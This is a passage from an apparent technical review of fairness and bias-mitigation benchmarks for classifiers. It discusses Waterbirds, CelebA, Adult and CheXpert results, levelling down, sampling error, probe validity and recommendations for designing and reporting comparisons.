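| Group DRO | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

The results tables don't include an ordinary classifier (ERM). On CelebA and UrbanCars, scores differ widely between methods, which suggests that some of them improve a lot on ERM. On Waterbirds, five quite different methods score between 94.0% and 94.8%, so ERM might have come close in this setup too. However, it reached only 60% in the study by Sagawa and colleagues and 74% in the one by Kirichenko and colleagues.

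Group DRO's low scores here are probably due to its settings. Alavi measured 80.5% for it on UrbanCars, four times the figure here, and 86.3% on Waterbirds. Sarridis and colleagues took method-specific settings from the original papers but trained most methods with a weight decay of 0.0001, which is probably too weak for Group DRO. JTT got its own learning rate and a weight decay of 1. The team also developed three of the methods compared, BAdd, MAVias and FLAC, and may have known how to set these up better than the others.

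Two earlier benchmarks did include ERM. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023) compared eleven algorithms on medical images and found that none was significantly fairer than ERM, whereas the rule for selecting models had a large effect. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, which covers images, text and health data, and found that algorithms improved worst-group accuracy when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class, but helped little when an attribute was merely rare or when some groups were missing from the training data.

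Much of the disagreement comes from how groups are defined. In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiment, ERM was right for only 41% of blond men, and Group DRO could more than double that. But only about 2% of the men in CelebA are blond. If ERM is right for 99% of dark-haired men, its accuracy for all men is about 98%, and a benchmark that groups people by sex alone would show no problem with men. Raising accuracy on blond men from 41% to 89% would add only about one point to accuracy for all men, and losing about one point on dark-haired men would cancel that gain. The same network could therefore count as a great success when groups are defined by both sex and the label, hair color, but fail the no-harm criterion when they are defined by sex alone.

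## Do results on artificial biases carry over to real groups?

Classifiers tend to be less fair when a group is rare or when group membership predicts the label, both on coloured digits and on census records. However, the methods rank differently on real groups than on artificial biases. Some of the contrast between artificial and real biases comes from how researchers split and balance their data.

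### From background colour to age

Reddy and colleagues checked their digit results on Adult, a census dataset where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They could not adjust the bias by recolouring, as they had with the digits, so they changed the age limits of the "disadvantaged" group until its ratio of high to low earners was close to one they had used for the digits.

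| Ages in the group | Share of high earners who belong to it | Share of low earners who belong to it | People in the balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–43 | 50% | 50% | 7,336 |
| 32–35 | 10% | 10% | 1,708 |
| 71–74 | 1% | 1% | 208 |
| 38–59 | 66% | 33% | 5,480 |
| Under 30 | 6% | 36% | 908 |

Moving the age limits changes who is in the group as well as how large it is. A blue digit differs from a red one only in its background, but the groups aged 71 to 74 and 32 to 35 differ in much more than size. If a classifier is less fair to the older group, the cause could be the group's rarity or the different ways its members earn their income. In the fourth row, the supposedly disadvantaged group is over-represented among high earners.

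Age also can't reproduce a strong correlation. The last row is the closest match to the digit setting in which colour predicts the label 90% of the time, but its bias is only about 0.09 on Li and Vasconcelos's 0-to-1 measure, compared with 0.53 for the digits. Even among people aged 30 or over, about two thirds are low earners, so a classifier given only age could do no better than predict a low income for everyone. Reddy and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the small grey box, because age is just one of 112 inputs and Adult has no counterpart to the contrast between a large background and a small box.

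These are the equalized odds scores on three of the versions:

| Method | Ages 25–43 (balanced) | Ages 71–74 (rare) | Under 30 (correlated with income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer perceptron | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| CFair | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| CFair with the ordinary classification loss | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LAFTR, four versions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.83 |
| FFVAE | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

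Every score is lower in the second and third columns than in the first, as on the digits. Reddy and colleagues also report that correlation caused a big drop for all models, larger than the drop from rarity. This holds for the perceptron, LAFTR and FFVAE, but CFair lost only 0.02 when age was correlated with income and 0.18 when the group was rare.

CFair did better than LAFTR with the correlated ages but worse on the digits at (0.1, 0.9), where it scored 0.67 and LAFTR 0.85. The unequal encoders on Adult, discussed earlier, could explain this reversal. CFair's balanced classification loss is an unlikely reason, since the version without it scored 0.97. Running both methods on Adult with the same encoder would be an easy way to find out more.

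Reddy and colleagues also used Adult to test whether methods can be combined. Adding FFVAE's split representation to CFair improved equalized odds by 6% on average and accuracy by about 1%. Adding it to LAFTR improved equalized odds by 11% but reduced accuracy by 13%, which looks like a poor tradeoff. Reddy and colleagues did not try either combination on the digits.

### Sampling error in small test sets

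Some of the differences on Adult are too small to interpret, because balancing a test set means discarding people until all four combinations of age group and income class are equally large. For ages 71 to 74, that leaves 208 people, or 52 in each combination. If the true positive rate is p in both groups and each combination has m people, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

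√(2 × p(1 − p) / m)

With p = 0.7 and m = 52, the standard error is √(0.42/52) ≈ 0.09. Two groups that the classifier treats identically could easily differ by 0.1 in the test, and would differ by more than 0.18 about one time in twenty. The standard error falls to 0.04 with the 908 people in the correlated version and to 0.015 with the 7,336 in the balanced one.

This kind of noise also lowers the equalized odds score, because the score counts a gap in either direction. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups, so it is perfectly fair by this measure. Its expected score is about 0.99 on the largest test set but 0.94 on the smallest. Part of the apparent loss of fairness for ages 71 to 74 may therefore come from the small size of the test set.

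The ranking in that column is also unreliable. Each equalized odds score has a standard error of about 0.06, and the perceptron, LAFTR and CFair lie within 0.07 of one another. Because all methods are tested on the same 208 people, they share some of the error, and the comparison is a little more precise than the standard errors suggest. Averaging over three seeds doesn't help, because all three networks are tested on those same people. Reporting each method's best test score over several settings makes the ranking even less reliable, since it favors settings that happen to suit these people.

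CFair's lead over LAFTR in the correlated version is more reliable. The difference is 0.14, with a standard error of at most about 0.04, so the reversal in the two methods' ranking is unlikely to be due to which people were in the test set.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Tan and colleagues found a sharper contrast in their NH-Fair benchmark. DFR, which refits only the last layer, raised the equalized odds score from 66.5% to 97.8% on Waterbirds but left it at about 82% on CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and the groups were men and women. Because many other methods also did well on Waterbirds, Tan and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations, such as those with backgrounds, may be easier to fix than disparities between social groups. They advise against relying on Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

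If background bias were easier to mitigate, most methods should close more of ERM's equalized odds gap on Waterbirds than on CelebA. The table shows how much of that gap each method removed, calculated from average scores.

| Method | Waterbirds: score | Waterbirds: share of gap removed | CelebA: score | CelebA: share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5% | – | 81.9% | – |
| DFR | 97.8% | 93% | 81.8% | 0% |
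| OxonFair | 95.0% | 85% | 78.1% | Gap grew by 21% |
| Resampling | 90.9% | 73% | 81.8% | −1% |
| FSCL | 90.0% | 70% | 85.5% | 20% |
| GapReg | 87.5% | 63% | 93.9% | 67% |
| Mixup | 81.4% | 44% | 87.1% | 29% |
| MCDP | 73.0% | 19% | 89.6% | 43% |

GapReg and MCDP both add a term to the loss that penalizes differences between groups. GapReg removed about the same share of the gap on CelebA as on Waterbirds, and MCDP removed a larger share on CelebA. The methods that did very well on Waterbirds but failed on CelebA include the two that rebalance the data, DFR and resampling. So the gap on CelebA can be reduced, but with methods like GapReg and MCDP rather than by rebalancing.

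All seven methods were more accurate than ERM on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the four that narrowed the gap all lost accuracy, from one point for GapReg to six for MCDP. The data splits would produce this pattern whatever the bias was about. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 waterbirds appear over water and only 56 over land, but the test images are split evenly between the two backgrounds, so a network that stops using the background gains accuracy. Tan and colleagues split CelebA at random, so sex predicts wavy hair in the test set just as it does in training, and a network that stops using sex loses useful information.

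*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) argues that methods that remove sensitive information from a representation assume the training data contain a bias that will be absent in use. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, that assumption is false, and such methods are futile if the goal is performance. They may help when the distribution changes. The paper hypothesizes that whether they do depends on what causes the bias in the training data and how much sensitive information the inputs contain.

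The argument explains why greater fairness lowers accuracy on CelebA, but not why DFR left the equalized odds score unchanged. The data used to refit the last layer are a more likely cause of that. Kirichenko and colleagues balance this set over combinations of label and attribute, while Tan and colleagues describe theirs as balanced across the sensitive groups. If that means equal numbers of men and women, the set keeps the link between sex and hair. Suppose 45% of the women and 15% of the men have wavy hair. A set with as many men as women would still contain three wavy-haired women for every wavy-haired man, so sex would still help the new last layer predict hair. On Waterbirds, the same method removes the link between bird and background, because the validation images supplied with the dataset show each kind of bird about equally often on land and on water.

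The rule for selecting models works in the same direction, because it favours networks that beat ERM in both groups on validation data. With CelebA's random split, a network that ignores sex will tend to lose accuracy, so the rule will tend to select one that behaves like ERM instead. On Waterbirds, the rule favours networks that ignore the background.

When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced by both label and sex, DFR raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour on CelebA by 41 points. On Waterbirds, the gain was 18 points, from 74.9% to 92.9%. Blond hair may be easier to recognise than wavy hair, but the sensitive attribute is the same in both tasks. A bias that involves sex is therefore not always harder to fix than one that involves backgrounds. A direct test would repeat the comparison with wavy-hair validation and test sets in which sex and hair are unrelated, or with Waterbirds split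 at random.

ERM also leaves less bias to fix on most of NH-Fair's other datasets. Its equalized odds score is already about 95% or higher on UTKFace, FairFace, Facet and Fitz17k, so no method could have gained 31 points there. Tan and colleagues are right that success on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how a method will do on such datasets, but this is partly because ERM fails so badly on Waterbirds.

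### Choosing a benchmark that resembles the problem

Method rankings also differ from one artificial benchmark to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies and found that results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

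They propose a measure of how much a spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of a task:

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted network) / P(worst group's labels | ERM network)]

Both networks have the same architecture, but the reweighted one is trained with group upweighting, so using the spurious feature lowers its training loss by less. A high K means reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, and a K near zero means it makes little difference. Unlike the measure of Li and Vasconcelos, K also depends on how easily a particular network can learn the spurious feature and the real one.

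| Dataset | Source of the bias | K |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | Found in the data | 2.39 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Found in the data | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | Made by pasting birds onto backgrounds | 1.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Found in the data | 1.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Made by colouring digits | 0.80 |
| NICO++ | Found in the data | −0.47 |

The artificial datasets lie in the middle of the range, and the three datasets about people all have a K of 1 or more, so the datasets don't seem to divide simply into easy artificial biases and hard social ones. On CelebA, DFR was the best of the 22 methods that Bell and colleagues evaluated, with 87.8% worst-group accuracy. NICO++ has a negative K, so spurious correlation is probably not what makes it difficult, and a method designed to remove such correlations has little to remove.

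Bell and colleagues advise people to calculate K for their own data and trust the benchmark with the closest value. This is more informative than averaging over benchmarks that measure different things. But it requires group labels for that data, and errors in those labels make K less reliable. Two datasets with the same K can also differ in ways that affect how well a method works, such as whether the correlation will still hold when the classifier is in use.

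### Medical images with a reversed correlation

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied exactly that. They trained classifiers on three datasets, each with one feature that could serve as a shortcut:

- Morpho-MNIST: digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with thin or thick lines as the shortcut
- CheXpert: fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
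- OCT: deposits under the retina (drusen) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut

The researchers selected the training images so that the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. In CheXpert, for example, 95% of the images of one sex showed an effusion, compared with only 5% of the images of the other. Sex is a real attribute, but the strength of its link to the disease is artificial. They tested every network on the dataset's original test images, on a balanced set with no correlation between shortcut and label, and on a set with the correlation reversed.

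Apart from ERM, they tested rebalancing, which repeats examples of the rare combinations, and an adversary like LAFTR's. The other methods split the representation into a part z₁ that predicts the disease and a part z₂ that predicts the shortcut, and minimise

classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

D is meant to measure how strongly the two parts, z₁ and z₂, depend on each other. Distance correlation compares the distances between examples in z₁ with those in z₂, and is zero only if the parts are independent. MINE trains a second network to estimate how much information the parts share. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much the distributions of z₁ and z₂ differ.

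The table gives the AUC in percent on the original, balanced and reversed test sets, in that order.

| Method | Digits, by line thickness | Effusion, by sex | Drusen, by image filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Adversary | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |
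| Distance correlation | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
| MINE | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| MMD | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |

This is the best evidence so far that mitigation can help with a real attribute without reducing performance. On the original CheXpert test images, rebalancing raised the AUC from 79% to 88%. On the reversed set, ERM's AUC of 46% was worse than guessing, and rebalancing raised it to 84%. NH-Fair could not have detected such a gain, because its random splits keep the training correlation in the test set. However, Müller and Berens report the AUC only for all patients together, so their results don't show whether men and women gained equally.

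Some methods carried over better than others. On the reversed sets, the adversary alone closed about 80% of the gap between ERM and the best method for both line thickness and the image filter, but only 46% for sex. Distance correlation alone closed 40% and 58% of the gap for the two artificial features and 8% for sex. Testing these two methods only on artificial shortcuts would therefore have overstated how well they work for sex. Rebalancing closed more of the gap for sex (97%) than for the filter (67%). Effusion is also harder to recognise than the other two labels, so these differences may not be due to sex itself.

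MMD's results may be weak because the penalty, as Müller and Berens define it, is lowest when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution. Two identical copies would therefore minimize the penalty, even though they depend on each other completely. Müller and Berens suspect that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

Rebalancing matched the best methods on CheXpert, even though a simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the disease part of the representation 67% of the time, compared with 85% for ERM and 54% when distance correlation was added to rebalancing. This supports Reddy and colleagues' suspicion, based on other data, that fairer results come mostly from balancing the groups. Adding distance correlation gained only one point on the reversed CheXpert set, well within the variation between runs, but eight points on the eye scans. MINE did about as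 well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on CheXpert, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

The gains depend on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label in training. For the digits, Müller and Berens saw no substantial gain on the reversed set until the shortcut matched the label more than 85% of the time, and for the eye scans until about 90%. For sex in CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. As a real example of correlations as extreme as 95%, Müller and Berens cite a collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source, and networks learned to recognise that source. In such data a network may also use a second shortcut once a method has removed the first, which an experiment with one known shortcut can't detect.

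## How should a reported fairness gain be read, and what should a new comparison report?

A smaller gap between groups is an improvement only if the worse-off group has gained, so a reader should first look for each group's score with and without the method. The reader should also check whether all the scores in a table row come from the same networks, whether the researchers ran the rival methods themselves, and which labels each method received.

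### Levelling down

Suppose a screening system finds 80% of the cancers in one group of patients and 60% in another. A method could close the gap by finding 80%, 70% or 50% in both groups. A table that lists only the gap would show zero in all three cases.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, examined fairness gains on CelebA. They predicted 13 facial attributes, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and compared each method with ERM in the same code. The existing methods, which included oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap, all lowered accuracy for both the worse-off and better-off groups, and the gaps narrowed because the better-off group lost more.

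Their explanation starts from three sources of error in each group: noise (inconsistent labels), bias in the statistical sense (what the model cannot fit) and variance (what it gets wrong on new data because it learned from one particular sample). The expected accuracy gap between groups A and B is then

|(noise + bias + variance in A) − (noise + bias + variance in B)|

A large image network fits its training data almost perfectly, so the remaining gap between groups comes only from a difference in variance. A fairness penalty calculated on the training images therefore has almost nothing to correct. It can still disturb training and make the classifier worse overall, which often narrows the gap. This argument applies only to measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, which excludes demographic parity. Mitigation doesn't always make the classifier worse. In the benchmark of Tan and colleagues,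 several methods helped both groups on some datasets.

If variance is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending a generative network's internal codes for similar faces. In one experiment with 10,000 training images, this raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so ranking by gap alone would have placed the method below ERM. In another of their experiments, the worse-off group's accuracy was 90.2% with RandAugment, 89.6% with the generated faces and 89.2% with neither.

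Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe how the same problem can arise without an overfitted network. Most methods look for the most accurate classifier among those with equal rates, and changing uncertain predictions loses the least accuracy. If a patient has a 48% chance of cancer, changing the prediction from negative to positive loses 0.04 correct predictions on average (0.52 − 0.48). For a patient with a 20% chance, it loses 0.60. Raising the worse-off group's rate to 80% would mean changing many predictions for patients with a low chance of cancer. Changing borderline predictions in both groups loses less accuracy, and it equalises the rates by raising one and lowering the other.

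They ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. For the Fairlearn test, they first deepened the decision trees from 4 levels to 10 so that the model could treat the groups differently, and a simpler model might have given a different result. They also concede that such results can't show whether the better-off group's loss was necessary. Russell is an author of both papers, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

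Their remedy is a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that criteria based on a threshold, or on the position of the worst-off, can also permit levelling down. For example, if the detection rates for two groups fall from 95% and 85% to 80% each, the system still meets the 80% minimum. The paper also argues that "levelling up" isn't a single criterion, because someone must still decide which rate needs a minimum. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents this levelling down by combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, much as the no-harm criterion does.

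Some losses are unavoidable when resources are limited. If a clinic has 100 screening places for two groups, giving ten more to one takes ten from the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that limited resources impose from those that the fairness method adds. Recognising hair colour in photographs doesn't use up places, so limited resources can't explain a loss on that task.

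Levelling down also occurs outside benchmarks. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the adjustment improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The metrics do not require total views to stay the same.

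### The best score in every column

A single row in the CI-MNIST tables of Reddy and colleagues can combine the best scores of several models. The researchers picked these scores on the test set. They disclose this and explain that they didn't want to choose a compromise between accuracy and fairness for the reader. If one setting gave 90% accuracy and an equalized odds score of 0.70, and another gave 75% and 0.95, the row would list 90% and 0.95, even though no setting achieved both.

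For example, the FFVAE row for the case with the fewest blue images (25 per class) lists 92% accuracy on red images, 51% on blue ones and an equalized odds score of 0.76. On a balanced test set, the score can't exceed one minus the accuracy gap, so a network with those two accuracies could score at most 0.59. No setting exceeded 51% on blue images, so any setting that scored 0.76 classified at most 75% of red images correctly, 17 points below the listed 92%.

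Choosing settings on test data also favors methods with more settings to try. If the settings' scores differ only by chance, the best of five exceeds their average by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the best of nine by about 1.5. Reddy and colleagues tried nine combinations for FFVAE but only five coefficients each for LAFTR and CFair.

Scores selected this way are still useful as upper limits on a method's performance. When colour predicted the label 99% of the time, the best equalized odds score for any version of LAFTR was 0.34, and a different selection rule could not have raised it. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for identifying failures than for ranking methods. To rank methods, researchers should fix a selection rule in advance, apply it to validation data, and report every number in a method's row from the networks that rule selects.

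### Baselines from other papers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, report 87.0% worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. But they took the baseline scores from the original papers and describe the table as giving "reported rather than controlled comparisons", so the 3.1-point lead may partly come from differences in code, training length or model selection. About three quarters of the lead comes from CivilComments, where ProME is 7.0 points ahead of GSR, compared with 0.2 points on Waterbirds.

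Their controlled experiments are more informative. ProME splits the training set in two according to how clearly each example resembles its own class, then penalises the encoder for doing unequally well on the two halves. It saves several versions of the encoder along the way, refits the last layer of each on balanced validation data, as DFR does, and keeps the best. The paper compares four variants on Waterbirds:

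| Variant | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | Worst-group accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by resemblance to the class | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by the size of the loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split taken from a separate, frozen encoder | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Before refitting, the variants differ by up to 12 points. After refitting, they differ by at most 1.3 points, which is less than the variation between seeds for some of them, and the variant closest to the published method ranks last. On CivilComments, with shorter training, refitting reduces the differences from 10.0 points to 0.3. In these experiments, therefore, the new way of training the encoder adds little after refitting.

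Choosing among several refitted encoders may matter more. On CelebA, refitting a single saved encoder gave 86.9%, while choosing the best of several gave 89.3% to 89.9%. Other methods could use the same selection, but DFR's copied score of 88.3% was obtained without it.

Researchers who can't rerun every competing method should at least rerun ERM and the strongest competing method in their own code, with the same options for saving and selecting models. They should first check that their code roughly reproduces that method's published score. They should also mark any copied numbers in the table.

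### Which group labels, and where

Wang, Li and colleagues sort the methods in their table by access to group labels, which other papers could easily copy. Their categories separate labels that help to train the encoder, labels that only help to choose settings, and validation labels that also help to fit the last layer. A simple yes or no would hide large differences, as they showed by keeping ProME's encoder fixed and refitting its last layer on two different sets of group-balanced images:

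| Dataset | Images in the smallest training group | Last layer fitted on training images | Last layer fitted on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 87.6% | 89.4% |

Both versions use group labels. On Waterbirds, taking them from the validation set rather than the training set adds 18.7 points, six times ProME's average lead over GSR, possibly because the encoder has already fitted the training images, which makes them a poor guide to which features work on new images. The choice of set matters much less when the smallest group has more than a thousand images.

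A method that uses no group labels should be compared with others that use none, and a method that fits weights on labelled validation images should be compared with plain DFR on the same images. Some methods also need an attribute such as sex or age at prediction time, so anyone who can't ask users for it can't use those methods, however well they score.

### Claims that a method removes the attribute

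Papers on fair representations often claim that the encoder has removed the sensitive attribute. The usual check is a probe, such as the classifier that Reddy and colleagues used to recover background colour from frozen encoders. They trained it on each CI-MNIST training set and tested it on balanced data, where guessing is right half the time:

| Share of blue images in training | Plain MLP | Plain CNN | CFair | LAFTR, four versions |
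|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 56% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 10% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 95–100% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 100% | 78–86% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 50% | 100% | 67–80% |

In the balanced setting, colour was far easier to recover from LAFTR than from the plain CNN, yet all of these models had equalized odds scores between 0.97 and 0.99. A classifier can leave available information unused, so a probe score is a poor substitute for measuring the classifier's decisions. LAFTR's figures are also uncertain because each is the "best" over five settings, and Reddy and colleagues don't say whether that means the highest or the lowest probe accuracy. If it means the highest, LAFTR's 99% probe accuracy may come from the setting with the weakest adversary.

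Further down the table, where blue images are rarer, LAFTR's apparent improvement at hiding colour could arise because the probe is trained on the same imbalanced data. With a blue share of 0.1%, the probe trains on 50 blue images and 49,950 red ones, so it can reach 99.9% training accuracy by always predicting "red". On the balanced test set, that prediction is right 50% of the time, the same accuracy expected if LAFTR had removed colour completely.

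An idealised calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose colour shifts one number in the representation, which otherwise varies normally, and the probe has unlimited data and learns the best possible cut-off for its training set. If blue images have a share π and lie d standard deviations above red ones, that cut-off is d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d above the red average. As blue becomes rarer, the cut-off moves up and the probe calls fewer images blue. Its accuracy on balanced test data is then:

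| Distance between the colours (d) | Trained with 50% blue | Trained with 10% blue | Trained with 0.1% blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 88% | 61% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The representation is the same in every column, so the probe's training data causes the whole decline. The first row matches the CNN's fall from 56% to 50%, and the last matches CFair, whose representation separates the colours so clearly that even 50 blue images are enough. LAFTR's decline looks like the rows between them. Its encoder also changed from one training set to the next, so some of the decline may reflect a real change in the representation, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

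In the Adult census data, people aged 71 to 74 make up about 1% of the training set. When they were the sensitive group, the probe scored 52% to 55% on LAFTR and 54% on CFair. It also scored 54% on the control, a plain perceptron that is not trained to hide age.

Correlated training sets can also mislead a probe. If 99% of even digits are red and 99% of odd ones are blue, a probe can learn to predict colour from the digit, which fails on balanced data. Researchers should therefore train the probe on equal numbers of images from every combination of attribute and label, preferably images the encoder has not seen. They should also report the probe's score on an ERM encoder with the same architecture, and try more than one kind of probe. Success proves that the information is present, but a probe can fail even when the information is there. This matters most when other people will reuse the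 encoder, since a new last layer may use information the old one did not.

### Two sets of recommendations

Shrestha and colleagues end their comparison of seven methods with four recommendations:

- Compare against several leading methods under fair conditions.
- Use datasets that let researchers control the number and strength of biases, along with realistic ones.
- Test for biases that the method received labels for and for biases it did not.
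- Say whether the test distribution influenced model selection, and try selecting on other distributions too.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, start from the problem a user wants to solve. In their view, four choices make published results hard to compare: the stage at which a method intervenes (data, training or output), how it forms the groups, which fairness measure it targets, and whether the output is a yes-or-no decision or a score. Their benchmark covers ten methods on six tabular datasets, and measures the violation of a fairness criterion as

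largest value over all groups of |group's rate / overall rate − 1|

If 30% of all people and 24% of one group receive a positive prediction, that group's violation is |0.24/0.30 − 1| = 0.2. Users set a limit on the violation and look for the method that performs best within that limit.

Two of the four choices had large effects in the main example, predicting who has public health insurance. For the untreated network, the demographic parity violation was 0.046 with two groups but 0.48 with groups that combine sex, age and race. The output format mattered just as much for Error Parity, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. When judged on yes-or-no decisions, it lost at most 1.3 points of accuracy when sex, age and race each had to meet the limit separately. When judged on scores, it had an AUC of 68% to 70%, against 81.2% for the untreated network. Correctly reported results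 could therefore rank the method near the top or near the bottom, depending on the output format.

Defrance and colleagues also question the usual way of measuring how much accuracy is lost when a network is made fairer. In one dataset, people had guessed from descriptions whether students would succeed at school. The researchers trained networks on these guesses, then tested them on further guesses and on the students' real results. Fairer networks agreed less with the guesses but predicted the real results better. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the real results. An apparent loss of accuracy may therefore mean that a method has stopped copying biased labels. The dataset covers only 856 students, so the finding is a reason to look for similar datasets but not yet a general rule.

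The two sets of advice conflict on tuning. Shrestha and colleagues search for a learning rate and weight decay for each method. ABCFair chooses the general settings once, for the untreated network, and then varies only the strength of each method. Tan and colleagues criticise fixed settings because they may misrepresent a method. A separate search is better for ranking the methods, because some of them depend heavily on strong weight decay. ABCFair's procedure tests the narrower case of adding a method to an existing system without retuning it.

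Shrestha and colleagues and ABCFair also differ on group labels. Shrestha and colleagues urge the field to concentrate on implicit methods, because all five explicit methods scored below ERM on both Biased MNIST and GQA. ABCFair measures parity between known groups, and most of its methods need group labels. Simple rebalancing with labels can work very well when the concern is one recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex, as the chest X-ray results of Müller and Berens show. The advice of Shrestha and colleagues is more relevant when there are many biases or the biases are unknown. A comparison can serve users in both situations if it includes both kinds of method and reports them separately.

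### A crossed design

To find out whether a method's gain carries over to another network, researchers need to run every method on every network at every level of bias. This would fill gaps such as LAFTR with a convolutional encoder, which the CI-MNIST benchmark lacks. The quantity to compare is the gain over ERM in the same conditions:

gain = method's score − ERM's score, on the same network, dataset and bias level

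change in gain = gain on the new network − gain on the original network

A change near zero means that the gain transfers. Here is an invented example with equalized odds scores for two methods, A and B, at one bias level:

| | MLP | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gain of A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
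| Gain of B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share of ERM's gap that A removes | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of ERM's gap that B removes | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Method A performs better on the MLP, and method B performs better on the other two networks. A's raw score rises from one network to the next while its gain disappears, so raw scores alone would be misleading about how well A transfers.

The last two rows are included because ERM leaves less room for improvement on better networks. B's gain on the transformer is half its gain on the CNN, but B removes half of ERM's gap on both. Papers should report both the absolute gain and the share of ERM's gap removed, since the share becomes unstable when that gap is close to zero.

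A change in gain is noisier than a gain because it combines four averages. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ and each average covers n seeds, its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × 2σ/√n

With σ = 0.03 and ten seeds, the margin is 0.037, so A's change of −0.12 between the MLP and the CNN is clearly real, and B's change of −0.05 between the CNN and the transformer is probably real. With three seeds, the margin would be 0.068, and B's change would be too small to detect.

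A small experiment will rarely show a clear difference, so a change that isn't clearly different from zero is not yet evidence of transfer. To show transfer, researchers should decide beforehand how large a change they would tolerate, say 0.05 in either direction, and check that the whole interval lies within that range. B's change between the MLP and the CNN is 0 ± 0.037, so it would meet this standard.

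A new comparison should also include intermediate bias levels, because methods and networks differ little at the extremes. On CI-MNIST, LAFTR and both plain networks all did well on balanced data and badly when colour predicted the label 99% of the time. A pilot run with ERM can identify suitable intermediate levels.

### What it costs

Take six methods, one of which is ERM, three networks and four datasets, counting each bias level as a dataset. That makes 72 combinations. With 20 settings to search and ten final seeds for each combination, the total is

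6 × 3 × 4 × (20 + 10) = 2,160 runs

The search takes 1,440 of these runs and the final comparison takes 720. Each additional bias level adds 540 runs. The final comparison should use new seeds, because chance usually contributes to the score of a search's winning run.

This is feasible for small networks. Reddy and colleagues trained about 3,000 models in 14 days on two graphics processors, and at that pace 2,160 runs would take about ten days. Large pretrained networks could need many times more computation. If researchers have to do fewer runs, they can drop a dataset or two and still test every method on every network, because the results for a missing combination can't be recovered from the others. Cutting the seeds from ten to three would save 504 runs but nearly double the margin of error.

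### What to report

A reader can check most of the problems above if a paper gives the following:

- **Groups:** how the paper defines them, and how many examples each has in the training, validation and test sets, split by label.
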